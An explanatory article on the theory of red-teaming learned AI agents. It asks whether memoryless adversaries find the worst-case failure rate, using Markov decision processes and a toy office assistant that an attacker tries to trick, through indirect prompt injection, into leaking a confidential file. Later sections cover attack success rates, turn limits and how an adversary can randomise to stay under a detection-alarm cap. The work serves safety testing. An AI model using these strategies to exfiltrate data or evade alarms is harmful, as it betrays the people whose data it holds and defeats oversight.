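# Do memoryless adversaries suffice for worst-case red-teaming of learned agents?

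## What is a memoryless adversary, and what is it meant to measure?

Red-teaming is testing an AI system by trying to make it fail. A tester writes hostile messages, plants misleading documents or arranges awkward circumstances, and counts how often the system does something it must never do. The system under test is the *agent*, and the *adversary* is whoever or whatever chooses the agent's inputs or surroundings. The adversary may be a person, a script or another AI model trained for the purpose. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training and not from hand-written rules, so a tester usually cannot find its failures by reading its code and has to provoke them.

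A *memoryless* adversary chooses each move using only the current situation. Other adversaries plan over many turns and adjust to what has already happened. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) restates a classical theorem that in a finite model whose state is fully visible, the best memoryless strategy reaches a given set of states with as high a probability as any strategy, including those that use memory. If this carried over to real agents, a tester could estimate the worst case without building an adversary with memory. Whether it does depends on what "state", "memory" and "worst case" mean in a given test.

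### An assistant with a confidential file

An AI office assistant, for example, might read incoming messages and act on them. It can access a confidential file that must never leave the company, and the adversary can send it messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar real threat, called *indirect prompt injection*, in which an email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. The agent reads these instructions when its user asks for a summary of the inbox.

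A toy version can have just four states. The file is Closed or Open in the assistant's workspace, the assistant has Sent it out (the failure), or the assistant has Blocked the sender, after which nothing more happens. Each turn, the adversary sends either a routine request about the file or a hidden instruction to forward it. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Current state | Message | Next: Closed | Next: Open | Next: Sent | Next: Blocked |
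|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | routine request | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed | hidden instruction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Open | routine request | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | hidden instruction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a starting state (here Closed), a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

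A *history* is everything the adversary has observed and done so far, such as "Closed, routine request, Open, hidden instruction, Open". A *strategy* assigns each history a probability distribution over the next action. It is *memoryless* if it assigns the same distribution to all histories that end in the same state, and *deterministic* if, for each history, it puts all the probability on one action.

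Once the adversary has fixed a strategy, the outcome depends only on chance. The *reachability probability* is the probability that a run ever enters the failure state, Sent. To compute it, we multiply the transition probabilities along each path that reaches Sent, stopping at the first visit, and add the products. For example, an adversary might send routine requests while the file is Closed and hidden instructions while it is Open. The file eventually opens with probability 1. Each hidden instruction then succeeds with probability 0.2 and leaves the state unchanged with probability 0.5, so the reachability probability is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 + … = 0.4.

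### Folding the agent into its surroundings

The table has no column for the assistant's own decisions, although the assistant plainly makes some. They are inside the numbers. Write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability of moving to state s′ when the state is s, the adversary does a and the agent does b. Write π(b | s, a) for the probability that the agent does b after seeing a in state s. As long as π stays fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP with the transition probabilities

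P_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s, a) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

For the last row of the table, suppose that when the file is Open, a hidden instruction makes the assistant try to send it with probability 0.4, report the sender with probability 0.3 and ignore the message with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the company's mail filter stops half of all attempts to send. Then the probability of Sent is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the probability of Blocked is 0.3, and the probability of staying in Open is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5. Because these probabilities already include the assistant's behavior, the interaction between two parties becomes a decision problem for the adversary alone.

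Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used this reduction to attack simulated robots. Their two players move at the same time, so the victim's action depends on s alone, but the averaging is otherwise the same. They argue that a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, describe an MDP in game-theoretic terms as a two-player game in which one player is passive.

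The reduction guarantees that a one-party problem exists, but the adversary may not know the numbers that define it. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversary no access to the victim's weights, so it had to learn by playing, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward).

The formula also requires that π depend only on what the model counts as the state. In three of the four robot games, the victims were LSTMs, neural networks that carry an internal memory from one step to the next, so the positions of the bodies alone do not determine their action probabilities. The single-player problem as written leaves that memory out. Including it requires a larger state, which pairs the state of the environment with the contents of the agent's memory. The MDP built on such pairs is the *product model*.

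With language models, the choice of state can completely change what "memoryless" means. *There are Levels to It* (2025) treats the red-teaming of a fixed chat model as an MDP whose state is the entire conversation so far, including both the adversary's utterances and the model's replies. A memoryless adversary in that MDP reads the full transcript before every move, so in the ordinary sense it remembers everything. Calling an adversary memoryless therefore tells us little unless we know what the state contains.

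### Worst case, average case and attack success rate

The *worst-case failure probability* is the supremum of the reachability probability of failure over a stated class of adversaries, meaning the smallest number that this probability never exceeds for any adversary in the class. In the toy case, with the state visible, it is 0.4. The value depends on the class, and it falls to 0.1 if adversaries may send only hidden instructions, because such an adversary attacks while the file is still Closed and usually ends up Blocked.

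Average failure on ordinary inputs is a different quantity. If the assistant's colleagues send only routine requests, the average failure probability is exactly zero, and a tester who replays a year of office mail will find no failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed how badly random testing can mislead. It defines the average as p = E[c(X, Z)], where X is a starting condition drawn from the normal distribution, Z is all the remaining randomness, and c is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. One agent in the study, a simulated humanoid, had trained for 300,000 episodes and fell about once in 110,000. Random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find a fall, while an adversary that chose starting conditions using a learned failure predictor needed 33. That adversary acts only once per run, at the start, so memory within the run could not help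 it.

The most commonly published figure is a third one, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of test runs in which one particular adversary makes the agent fail. It can change a great deal with the adversary, even when the agent stays the same. In one of the robot games, a blocker had to keep a runner from the finish line. Against the same runner, a blocker that moved randomly won less than 1% of the time, a normally trained one won 47%, and the adversary trained by Gleave and colleagues won 86% without ever standing up. Anthropic reports a similar jump for its model Claude Sonnet 5, run with extended reasoning and without the extra detectors that screen for injected text. An automated attacker called Shade succeeded in 0.3% of attempts across 40 coding scenarios. A later version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 19.47% of attempts on the same scenarios.

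The phrase "share of runs" can refer to different measurements. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the attack success rate as an estimate, and what it estimates depends on the success criterion, the mix of attack goals, the attack conditions and how the tester aggregates attempts. They sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified harmful prompts from the chat model Llama 2 7B, and for 83% of the prompts at least one answer counted as a success. A prompt that works 1% of the time works at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) also cites earlier findings that the rate changes with attack budget, model configuration and prompt template. Worst-case estimates therefore need a model that includes the budget. If the adversary in the toy case can open a new address after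 each block and start again, five runs raise its chance of succeeding at least once from 0.4 to 1 − 0.6^5, about 0.92.

### What an adversary remembers

Some strategies remember part of the run's history but not all of it. Kiefer and colleagues distinguish strategies by what they may consult besides the current state. A *step counter* records only how many turns have passed. A *finite-memory* strategy stores one of finitely many values and updates it during the run; if only one value is possible, the strategy is memoryless. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Le Roux and Pérez, 2018) describes a finite-memory strategy as a small machine with one rule for updating the stored value and another for choosing the action.

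For the office assistant, in a test that stops after five turns, the numbers of deterministic rules look like this:

| Kind of adversary | Chooses its message from | Deterministic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | the state | 4 |
| Finite memory, two values | the state and one stored bit | 256 |
| Step counter | the state and the turn number | 1,024 |
| Full history | everything so far | 2^121, about 2.7 × 10^36 |

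Every level has infinitely many randomised versions. For example, a memoryless randomised adversary might send a hidden instruction with probability 0.1 whenever the file is Closed. The middle rows do not form a strict hierarchy. A step counter is not a special case of finite memory, because in a test without a time limit it needs unboundedly many values. Finite memory is not a special case of a step counter either, because a stored bit can record things that a step counter cannot.

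The last column shows the practical advantage of memoryless strategies. With n states and k actions, there are at most k^n deterministic memoryless strategies, however long the test runs. The number of strategies that use the full history grows without limit as the test gets longer, because the adversary needs an instruction for each history. In the toy case, there are 3^t different histories after t turns in which the run is still going. (Many of the 2^121 rules differ only after histories that they would never produce, but plenty remain.) k^n can also be large, since 20 states and 5 messages give about 95 trillion strategies. But if the transition probabilities are known, the tester doesn't have to try each strategy, because linear programming finds the best value in polynomial time, as Junges and colleagues note. For a learned agent with unknown probabilities, the advantage is smaller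 but still useful, because the tester can train an adversary that takes only the current observation as input.

Memory within a run is also different from what a tester learns between runs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants saw the conversation that led up to the attack and inserted one piece of text, and the agent then took a single turn. Each attempt was close to a memoryless attack, because participants could not react to the agent's answer within that run. They could, however, study the answer and try again with better text, so their search for attacks did use memory of earlier runs. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn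 vulnerability, reasoning that participants knew more than a real attacker would. But the rates underestimate what the best single-turn attacker with that knowledge could do, because they average in everyone's failed attempts.

### What an adversary sees

Having no memory is different from being unable to observe. Suppose the adversary gets no replies from the assistant and cannot tell whether the file is Open. If it is memoryless and deterministic, it must always send the same message, and it succeeds with probability 0 using routine requests or 0.1 using hidden instructions. A memoryless adversary can do better by randomising. Under a long string of routine requests, the file is Open about three-eighths of the time, so an occasional hidden instruction, sent at random, succeeds with probability close to 3/8 × 0.2 + 5/8 × 0.05 = 0.10625. Half of such instructions leave the run going for another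 attempt, which doubles the total to 0.2125. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this number by making hidden instructions rarer but can never reach it, which is why the definition of the worst case uses a supremum, not a maximum.

This blind adversary could not exceed 0.2125 even with a perfect record of its own past messages, but it could reach 0.4 with no memory if it saw the state. In other examples, where the adversary sees only a signal about the state (a *partially observable* MDP), memory can help a great deal. Holding the agent fixed does not let the adversary see more. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which studies attacks on groups of agents that each see part of their surroundings, makes the same reduction as Gleave and colleagues, and its attackers still face a partially observed problem.

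Three worst-case failure probabilities differ in what information the adversary can use. For V_mem, it uses only its current observation, with randomisation allowed. For V_hist, it uses its whole observed history. For V_full, it sees the full product state at every turn, including whatever the agent has stored in its own memory. Each adversary has at least the options of the one before, so V_mem ≤ V_hist ≤ V_full. For the blind adversary and the office assistant, which has no memory of its own in the toy model, V_mem and V_hist are both 0.2125 and V_full is 0.4.

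A test with a memoryless adversary can estimate V_mem at best, and only if the search for that adversary has gone well. Real attackers can keep notes, so a tester usually wants to know V_hist.

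## Why does memory add nothing in a finite, fully visible MDP?

A tester who measures V_mem also learns V_hist when the MDP has finitely many states, the adversary sees the current state, and the test counts a run as a failure if it ever enters a failure state. Against the office assistant with a visible workspace, for example, no adversary can exceed 0.4, however much of the run it remembers.

### The theorem and where it comes from

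Let T be a set of target states (here the failure states) in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. The theorem is that a single deterministic memoryless strategy maximises the probability of reaching T from every starting state, even among strategies that use the whole history, randomise, or do both.

Junges and colleagues state the result for a fixed starting state. The version above is slightly stronger, which helps in practice because a tester who varies the starting state does not need a new adversary each time.

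*Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) dates the study of MDPs to Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard in the 1950s and treats the irrelevance of history as well known. The usual reference for this result is Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem from the textbook that, with finitely many states and bounded rewards, some deterministic memoryless strategy maximises the expected sum of rewards. Reachability is the special case in which a run earns 1 on entering T and then stops.

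A quick argument makes the theorem look obvious, but it leaves a gap. Suppose an adversary finds the file Open on turn 2 and again on turn 9, and its plan from turn 9 onwards is more likely to succeed than its plan from turn 2 onwards. The same messages are available on both turns, with the same probabilities, so it could have used the better plan on turn 2 without remembering the turns in between. However, an adversary that keeps swapping its plan for one that starts with a delay may never attack. Most of a proper proof deals with this problem.

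### The Bellman equations

Attach a number x_s to each state s. The *Bellman equations* for reachability are:

- x_s = 1 if s is in T;
- x_s = 0 if no sequence of actions can lead from s to T;
- x_s = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · x_s′ for every other state.

In words, an action is worth the average value of the states it may lead to, and a state is worth as much as its best action. For the office assistant, Sent has value 1 and Blocked has value 0. Writing x_C and x_O for Closed and Open leaves two equations, with the routine request first and the hidden instruction second:

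x_C = max(0.7 x_C + 0.3 x_O, 0.5 x_C + 0.05)

x_O = max(0.5 x_C + 0.5 x_O, 0.5 x_O + 0.2)

A maximum is at least as large as each of its terms, so the equations give four inequalities, which simplify to x_C ≥ x_O, x_C ≥ 0.1, x_O ≥ x_C and x_O ≥ 0.4. The two values are therefore equal and at least 0.4, and setting both to 0.4 satisfies the equations.

Setting both to 0.7 also solves the equations, because the routine request then has an average value of 0.7 in either state and the hidden instruction has a lower one. The same is true of every number from 0.4 to 1. The true worst case is the smallest solution, which the equations alone do not identify.

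Specialists have missed this. Baier and colleagues state that the equations, as given above, have exactly one solution. The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* contained the same theorem until its 2013 errata added the condition that the sum of the values must be minimal. Le Roux and Pérez repeated the uncorrected version in 2018.

The extra solutions come from states that the adversary can cycle among forever. Le Roux and Pérez call a set of states an *end component* if the adversary can get from any state in the set to any other with probability 1 without leaving the set. Closed and Open form an end component, because an adversary that sends only routine requests moves back and forth between them forever. The value 0.7 for Closed then depends on the value 0.7 for Open, and vice versa.

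One way to find the smallest solution is *value iteration*. Start with v_0 = 1 on T and 0 everywhere else, and compute v_1, v_2 and so on by putting the latest values into the right-hand side of the third equation. The number v_n(s) is the highest probability of reaching T from s within n turns. For the office assistant, the first rounds give:

| Turns allowed | Best probability from Closed | Best probability from Open |
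|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.350 |
| 5 | 0.263 | 0.388 |
| 10 | 0.374 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.399 | 0.400 |

The values v_n never decrease as n grows and never exceed 1, so they converge to some limit v. This limit satisfies the Bellman equations. It is their smallest solution, because v_0 lies below every solution and each round preserves that order. An adversary that counts the turns left can achieve each v_n, so adversaries can get as close to v as they like. We still need to show that no adversary can exceed v and that a memoryless one reaches it exactly.

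### Why no adversary can exceed the solution

Suppose each state s has a number x_s between 0 and 1, with x_s = 1 for every state in T. Suppose also that no action raises this number on average, so Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · x_s′ ≤ x_s for every state s outside T and every action a. The limit v satisfies these conditions. We claim that no strategy, with or without memory, reaches T from s with probability greater than x_s.

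Let the run stop when it enters T, and suppose that the history so far ends in state s. The adversary can use the whole history to choose its action, but the probabilities of the next state depend only on s and that action. So the expected value of x on the next turn is at most x_s. This also holds if the adversary randomises, because the expectation is then a weighted average of numbers that are all at most x_s. The expected value of x therefore never rises from one turn to the next, and after n turns it is at most its starting value.

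After n turns, x equals 1 on runs that have entered T and is at least 0 on the others, so the probability of having entered T is at most the expected value of x. That expected value is at most the starting value of x. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever entering T. In their 2024 paper on reachability games, Kiefer and colleagues prove a similar lemma using martingale theory.

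In the office assistant example, the Open and Closed states both have a value of 0.4. If the adversary sends a hidden instruction while the file is Open, the average value of the next state is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4, so the adversary loses nothing. If it sends one while the file is Closed, the average is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.25. The adversary then loses 0.15 and cannot recover it later, because no action in any state raises the average value.

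This is also why randomising adds nothing here, although it helped the blind adversary, which could not match its message to the state.

### Why a memoryless adversary attains it

The obvious memoryless strategy, which picks in each state an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, is not always optimal.

Suppose a state has two actions: *go*, which leads straight to the target, and *wait*, which leads back to the same state. The state and the target both have value 1, so both actions have an average value of 1, which is the maximum. An adversary that always waits therefore makes a "best" choice on every turn but reaches the target with probability 0.

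The same problem arises with the office assistant. When the file is Open, a routine request and a hidden instruction both have an average value of 0.4. A strategy that always sends routine requests attains the maximum in both states but never makes the assistant leak anything.

So the strategy must choose a maximising action that makes progress towards the target. We can find such actions by building layers outwards from the target, T, which is layer 0. A state joins the next layer if one of its maximising actions has a positive probability of leading into a layer already built, and the strategy uses that action. Kiefer and colleagues build their strategy for games in the same way. For the office assistant, Open joins layer 1 because a hidden instruction may lead to Sent, and Closed joins layer 2 because a routine request may lead to Open. The resulting strategy uses routine requests while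 the file is Closed and hidden instructions while it is Open, and is the same one that scored 0.4 earlier.

Suppose some states with positive value do not join any layer. Let m be the highest value among them, and let U be the set of those states with value m.

- A maximising action in U cannot lead into a layer, or its state would have joined. It leads only to states with value m or less, and the average can equal m only if all of them have value exactly m. So it never leaves U.
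- Every other action in U has an average below m. There are finitely many of them, so there is a fixed gap δ > 0, no larger than m, by which they all fall short.
- Now lower the value of every state in U by δ. The maximising actions in U then have an average of m − δ, the other actions in U had at most that already, and no average anywhere else goes up.

Therefore, even after the numbers are lowered, no action raises them on average, so by the previous argument no adversary can exceed them. But value iteration produced adversaries that come arbitrarily close to the original, higher numbers. This is a contradiction, so every state with a positive value joins a layer.

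Let p be the smallest positive transition probability among the strategy's chosen actions. From any state in a layer, a run of the strategy moves to a lower layer with probability at least p, so in a model with n states it reaches T within the next n turns with probability at least p^n. A run that stayed among these states forever without reaching T would have to fail in infinitely many consecutive blocks of n turns, which has probability 0. With probability 1, the run therefore reaches either T, where the value is 1, or a state from which T is unreachable, where the value is 0.

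The expected value stays constant throughout because every chosen action attains the maximum. At the end, it equals the probability of having reached T. That probability is therefore v(s), the highest that any adversary can achieve, and the strategy depends only on the current state.

The office assistant is small enough to check against all four deterministic memoryless strategies:

| Message while Closed | Message while Open | Failure probability from Closed | Failure probability from Open |
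|---|---|---|---|
| routine | routine | 0 | 0 |
| routine | hidden | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| hidden | routine | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.1 | 0.4 |

One of the memoryless adversaries is best from both starting points, as the theorem requires. Adversaries with memory can match it. For example, one that does nothing the first time the file opens, so as to look harmless, and attacks from the second opening onwards also succeeds with probability 0.4. Waiting does not help because the toy assistant does not become more trusting. If it did, the same message would have different chances of success depending on what came before, so "Open" would no longer be a single state.

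### Computing the worst case

The inequalities that solved the office example work in general. For each state s outside T from which T can be reached, x_s must be at least the average value of each action, and we minimise the sum of all the x_s. This is a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem, and Baier and colleagues use it to show that the worst case can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the model. Minimising the sum rules out false solutions such as 0.7.

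Baier and colleagues consider this result more theoretical than practical, since most software uses value iteration. Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so a safety tester who stops early reports a worst case that is too low. In the office example, the tenth round raises the value for Closed by about 0.011, which looks like convergence, but the value is still 0.026 below the true value.

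Solvers can also contain bugs and rounding errors, so it helps to have answers that someone else can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates for this purpose and verifies their soundness in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The certificates follow the two halves of the proof. An upper-bound certificate is a list of state values that no action raises on average. A lower-bound certificate lists state values along with each state's distance to the target. That distance may count only steps that use actions whose average next value is at least the state's listed value, and it must be finite wherever the value is positive.

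For the office assistant, the value 0.4 passes both checks, with distance 1 for Open and 2 for Closed. The value 0.7 is a valid upper bound but fails as a lower bound. Only routine requests keep the average at 0.7, and they never lead to Sent on their own, so the distance is infinite. Each check takes one pass through the transition table. Chatterjee and colleagues added the certificates to Storm, a widely used program for analysing such models.

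### What the proof needs

The argument is short enough that one can see where each assumption does its work.

- The transitions must be Markov. If the same message in the same state had different effects after different histories, it would not have a single average value, and the upper bound would collapse. An agent with a memory that the state leaves out causes exactly this problem.
- The adversary must see the state, because its strategy has a separate instruction for each one.
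- It must know the probabilities. The theorem guarantees that a good memoryless strategy exists, but an adversary without the numbers may have no way of telling which one it is. If it has to learn them during the run, its history contains useful information.
- The goal must be plain reachability, with no deadline and no further conditions. A turn limit is enough to change the answer: with one turn left and the file Closed, the hidden instruction is the better choice (0.05 against 0), while with two or more turns left the routine request is.
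- There must be finitely many states and actions. Finiteness guaranteed that a best action exists, that the gap δ is positive, and that p is positive.

Modeling the problem as an MDP also assumes that only the adversary makes decisions. If the agent chooses its moves strategically and at the same time as the adversary, there may be no optimal strategy, even in a finite game.

Finiteness is the least restrictive of these conditions. Suppose first that there are finitely many states but infinitely many actions, because messages can be arbitrarily long. If message number i succeeds with probability 1 − 1/i and otherwise gets the sender blocked, there is no best message. But an adversary can get as close to certain success as it likes by choosing a large enough i, which requires no memory. Kiefer and colleagues prove that near-optimal memoryless strategies for reachability always exist in this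 case.

They also show that this depends on the goal. In their counterexample, a player tries to avoid a bad state forever, and action number i leads there with probability 1/2^(i+1). A memoryless player runs the same risk on every turn, so it eventually reaches the bad state with probability 1. A player with a step counter can choose a safer action each turn and keep the total risk as small as it likes.

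### Infinitely many states

Now suppose the set of states is itself infinite but *countable*, meaning the states can be labeled 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, an adversary might build up a false identity level by level. At level i it can either strike, which succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2^i and otherwise ends the run, or spend a turn moving up to level i + 1. A strike succeeds half the time at level 1, three-quarters of the time at level 2, and more than 99% of the time at level 7. The supremum of the success probability is 1, but no strategy attains it, because there is always a better level to strike from and an adversary that climbs forever never strikes.

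The finite proof fails at the gap δ. Every level has value 1, and only climbing attains the maximum. Striking at level i falls short by 1/2^i, which is always positive but has no positive lower bound across levels.

*Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations* (2015) gives an example of the same kind in a branching process, where objects multiply at random and the population can grow without limit. The controller can always improve its chance of producing a target object by delaying a particular step a little longer, so the chance approaches 1/2 without ever reaching it.

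Memory does not raise the worst-case value in a countable MDP when the adversary sees the state, so V_mem equals V_hist. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that deterministic memoryless strategies in any countable MDP can bring the reachability probability arbitrarily close to the supremum, and that a single such strategy can do this from every starting state. He also proved that if any optimal strategy exists, a deterministic memoryless one does too. Kiefer and colleagues cite both results. If the MDP is infinite, there may be no adversary that achieves the value exactly, but I doubt this matters to testers, since a measured failure rate has a margin of error anyway.

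A computer has limited storage, so a software agent and its digital surroundings have finitely many states, and the finite theorem covers them. But the number of states can be enormous. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible transcripts of 1,000 tokens.

A model of that size is too large to solve with a linear program. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) divides most of the available software into two groups. Some programs hold the complete set of states in the computer's memory and calculate the answer, while others simulate random runs and analyse the results statistically. Only simulation is feasible for a large agent, and it measures one adversary at a time, so the tester has to search for a strong one. Because of the theorem, that search can leave out every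 strategy with memory.

How much this narrows the search depends on how often different histories lead to the same state. In the office example, there are 243 histories in which the run is still going after five turns, and they can end in only two states. If the state is the whole transcript, different histories never lead to the same state, so the theorem still holds but doesn't narrow the search.

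## Which test goals need memory even when everything is visible?

The theorem covers only the goal of reaching a set of states with no deadline. Many tests have slightly different goals. A tester may stop each run after ten messages, count a run as a failure only if two things both go wrong, or care more about total damage than about any single event. The examples below change only the goal or the resources the adversary may use to reach it. The adversary still sees the state and knows the probabilities, and the agent still has no memory.

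### Turn limits

Suppose a test has a single running state in which the adversary can send one of two messages. Message *a* causes the failure with probability 0.5 and otherwise locks the adversary out. Message *b* causes it with probability 0.3 and otherwise changes nothing. With no turn limit, an adversary that keeps sending *b* eventually succeeds with probability 1.

With two turns, the best plan is *b* and then *a*, which succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The lockout costs nothing on the last turn. A deterministic memoryless adversary has to send the same message twice, which gives 0.5 for *a* and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 for *b*. It can do slightly better by randomising. If it sends *a* with probability p on each turn, it succeeds with probability

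(0.3 + 0.2p) · (1 + 0.7(1 − p)) = 0.51 + 0.13p − 0.14p²,

which peaks at about 0.54 when p is about 0.46. A tester who relies on that adversary puts the worst case 0.11 too low.

| Turns allowed | With a step counter | Best memoryless, deterministic | Best memoryless, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.510 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.755 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| 5 | 0.880 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
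| 10 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.972 |

From three turns on, randomising no longer helps, and each extra turn cuts the gap by 30%. The gap can also be small from the start. Against the office assistant, the memoryless strategy that was best without a turn limit succeeds within five turns with probability 0.251, compared with 0.263 for an adversary that counts turns.

*Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2012) bounds the size of the counter for models in which every chance event is a fair coin toss and every state has two exits. With n states, a counter of log log(1/ε) + n + 1 bits (logarithms to base 2) is enough to come within ε of the best probability, whatever the turn limit. If the limit is at least 2 · log(1/ε) · 2^n turns, the best memoryless strategy for the unlimited problem is already within ε. If the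 limit is shorter, the adversary can count every turn with a counter of this size. The paper also proves that some models need this much memory, up to a constant factor.

A memoryless adversary is nearly optimal in a long enough test, but the length required can be exponential in the number of states. In the examples behind this lower bound, the adversary waits for a random time and then chooses between a quick attack that works half the time and a slow one that is sure to work given enough time. To choose well, it has to know how much time is left. In one version, which has only 28 states, the slow attack needs twelve lucky coin tosses in a row. As time runs down, the quick attack becomes the better choice while more than 1,000 turns still remain.

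An exactly optimal strategy can require even more careful counting of the turns left. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen build models in which the best choices depend on the remainder when the number of turns left is divided by various primes. With the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, the model has 34 states besides the target, and every optimal strategy runs through a cycle of 210 turns. I don't expect a real agent to behave like this, and a tester who accepts a small error can ignore it.

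### Failures made of several events

An assistant holds a password in two halves and gives out either half on request. It fails if it gives out both halves in the same run. Its workspace looks the same after each answer, so there is only one state to see until the run ends.

An adversary with one bit of memory asks for the first half, records that it has it, and then asks for the second, so it always succeeds in two turns. A deterministic memoryless adversary asks for the same half every turn and never succeeds. A memoryless adversary that chooses between the halves with equal probability each turn gets both within two turns half the time. Without a turn limit, it eventually succeeds, taking three turns on average.

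Extra time doesn't always make up for missing memory. Suppose an assistant holds k passwords and starts by revealing one half of each, chosen at random. The adversary then gets one request per password. To collect them all, it must request the half it lacks each time, so it has to remember k bits, which takes 2^k memory values. A memoryless adversary can only guess which half it lacks, so with ten passwords it collects them all with probability 1/1,024. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) use a model with this structure in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* to prove that reaching several targets with certainty can take memory exponential in the number of targets.

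An adversary that has to trigger k events in a fixed order also needs memory, but only to track how many it has completed, which takes at most k + 1 values.

### Total damage

Suppose an agent hands out customer records, and a run counts as a failure once at least three have leaked. On each turn the adversary can ask for one record, which works with probability 0.8, or for two, which works with probability 0.7. A request that doesn't work ends the run.

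An adversary that asks for two records and then for one succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. One that always asks for one record succeeds with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and one that always asks for two with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The best random mixture of the two requests reaches about 0.523. To do better, the adversary has to know how many records it already has.

This goal differs from maximising the *average* damage, which needs no memory. Always asking for two records leaks about 4.7 records per run on average, against 4 for single requests, yet it is the least likely of these strategies to reach three. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives a similar example from commuting, in which someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average. Maximising the long-run average damage per turn also needs no memory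 in a finite model, according to earlier results reviewed in *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2021).

A budget works like a damage threshold, except that the adversary wants to stay below it. The adversary may have limited money, computing time or text to use before the failure occurs. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) states the general result that some optimal deterministic strategy depends only on the current state and the cost so far. In the paper's small example, the best probability of success is 0.25 with a budget of 0, 0.4 with a budget of 1, and 1 with no limit. The best strategy tries one route first and switches to the other when the budget runs low.

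### Limits on attempts and on detection

A limit on attempts is a budget in which only the attacks cost anything. It doesn't always call for memory. Suppose the office assistant's adversary may send any number of routine requests but at most m hidden instructions. Its best chance is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^m), or 0.2 for one instruction and 0.3 for two. The old memoryless strategy achieves this, because the best moment for the last hidden instruction is also the best moment for the first, namely when the file is Open. In the example with messages *a* and *b*, the last attempt calls for a different message, and there the adversary has to count. (Attempts spread over several runs against an unknown agent raise a separate issue, because the adversary also learns from them.)

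Detection can enter a test in several ways, and they differ in what the adversary needs.

The simplest rule is that the adversary must cause the failure before anyone detects it. A tester can treat detection as a state that ends the run, like Blocked in the office example. Then the goal is still plain reachability, and memory adds nothing. If the test allows up to k alarms, the adversary needs to know how many it has set off.

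A cap on the *probability* of detection is harder to handle because it can require the adversary to randomize. Suppose the adversary sends one message and the run ends. A loud message leaks the file with probability 0.6 and sets off an alarm with probability 0.4. A quiet one leaks it with probability 0.2 and sets off an alarm with probability 0.05. If the chance of an alarm must be at most 0.12, a deterministic adversary has to send the quiet message, so its chance of a leak is 0.2. An adversary that randomizes can send the loud message with probability 0.2 and the quiet one otherwise, which raises the chance of a leak to 0.28 and the chance of an alarm to exactly 0.12. Memory wouldn't help because the adversary sends only one message.

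*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) studies such trade-offs in general. In its first example, one action reaches the first of two targets with probability 0.6, another reaches the second with probability 0.8, and a third reaches each with probability 0.5. A player who randomises among them can get any weighted average of these results, so the answer is a curve of best trade-offs rather than a single worst-case number. The paper's method also handles caps, and it runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. Randour and colleagues restate the paper's result that randomised memoryless strategies are enough if the run stays in a target state once it gets there. If the run can continue after an alarm, the adversary may need to remember that it went off.

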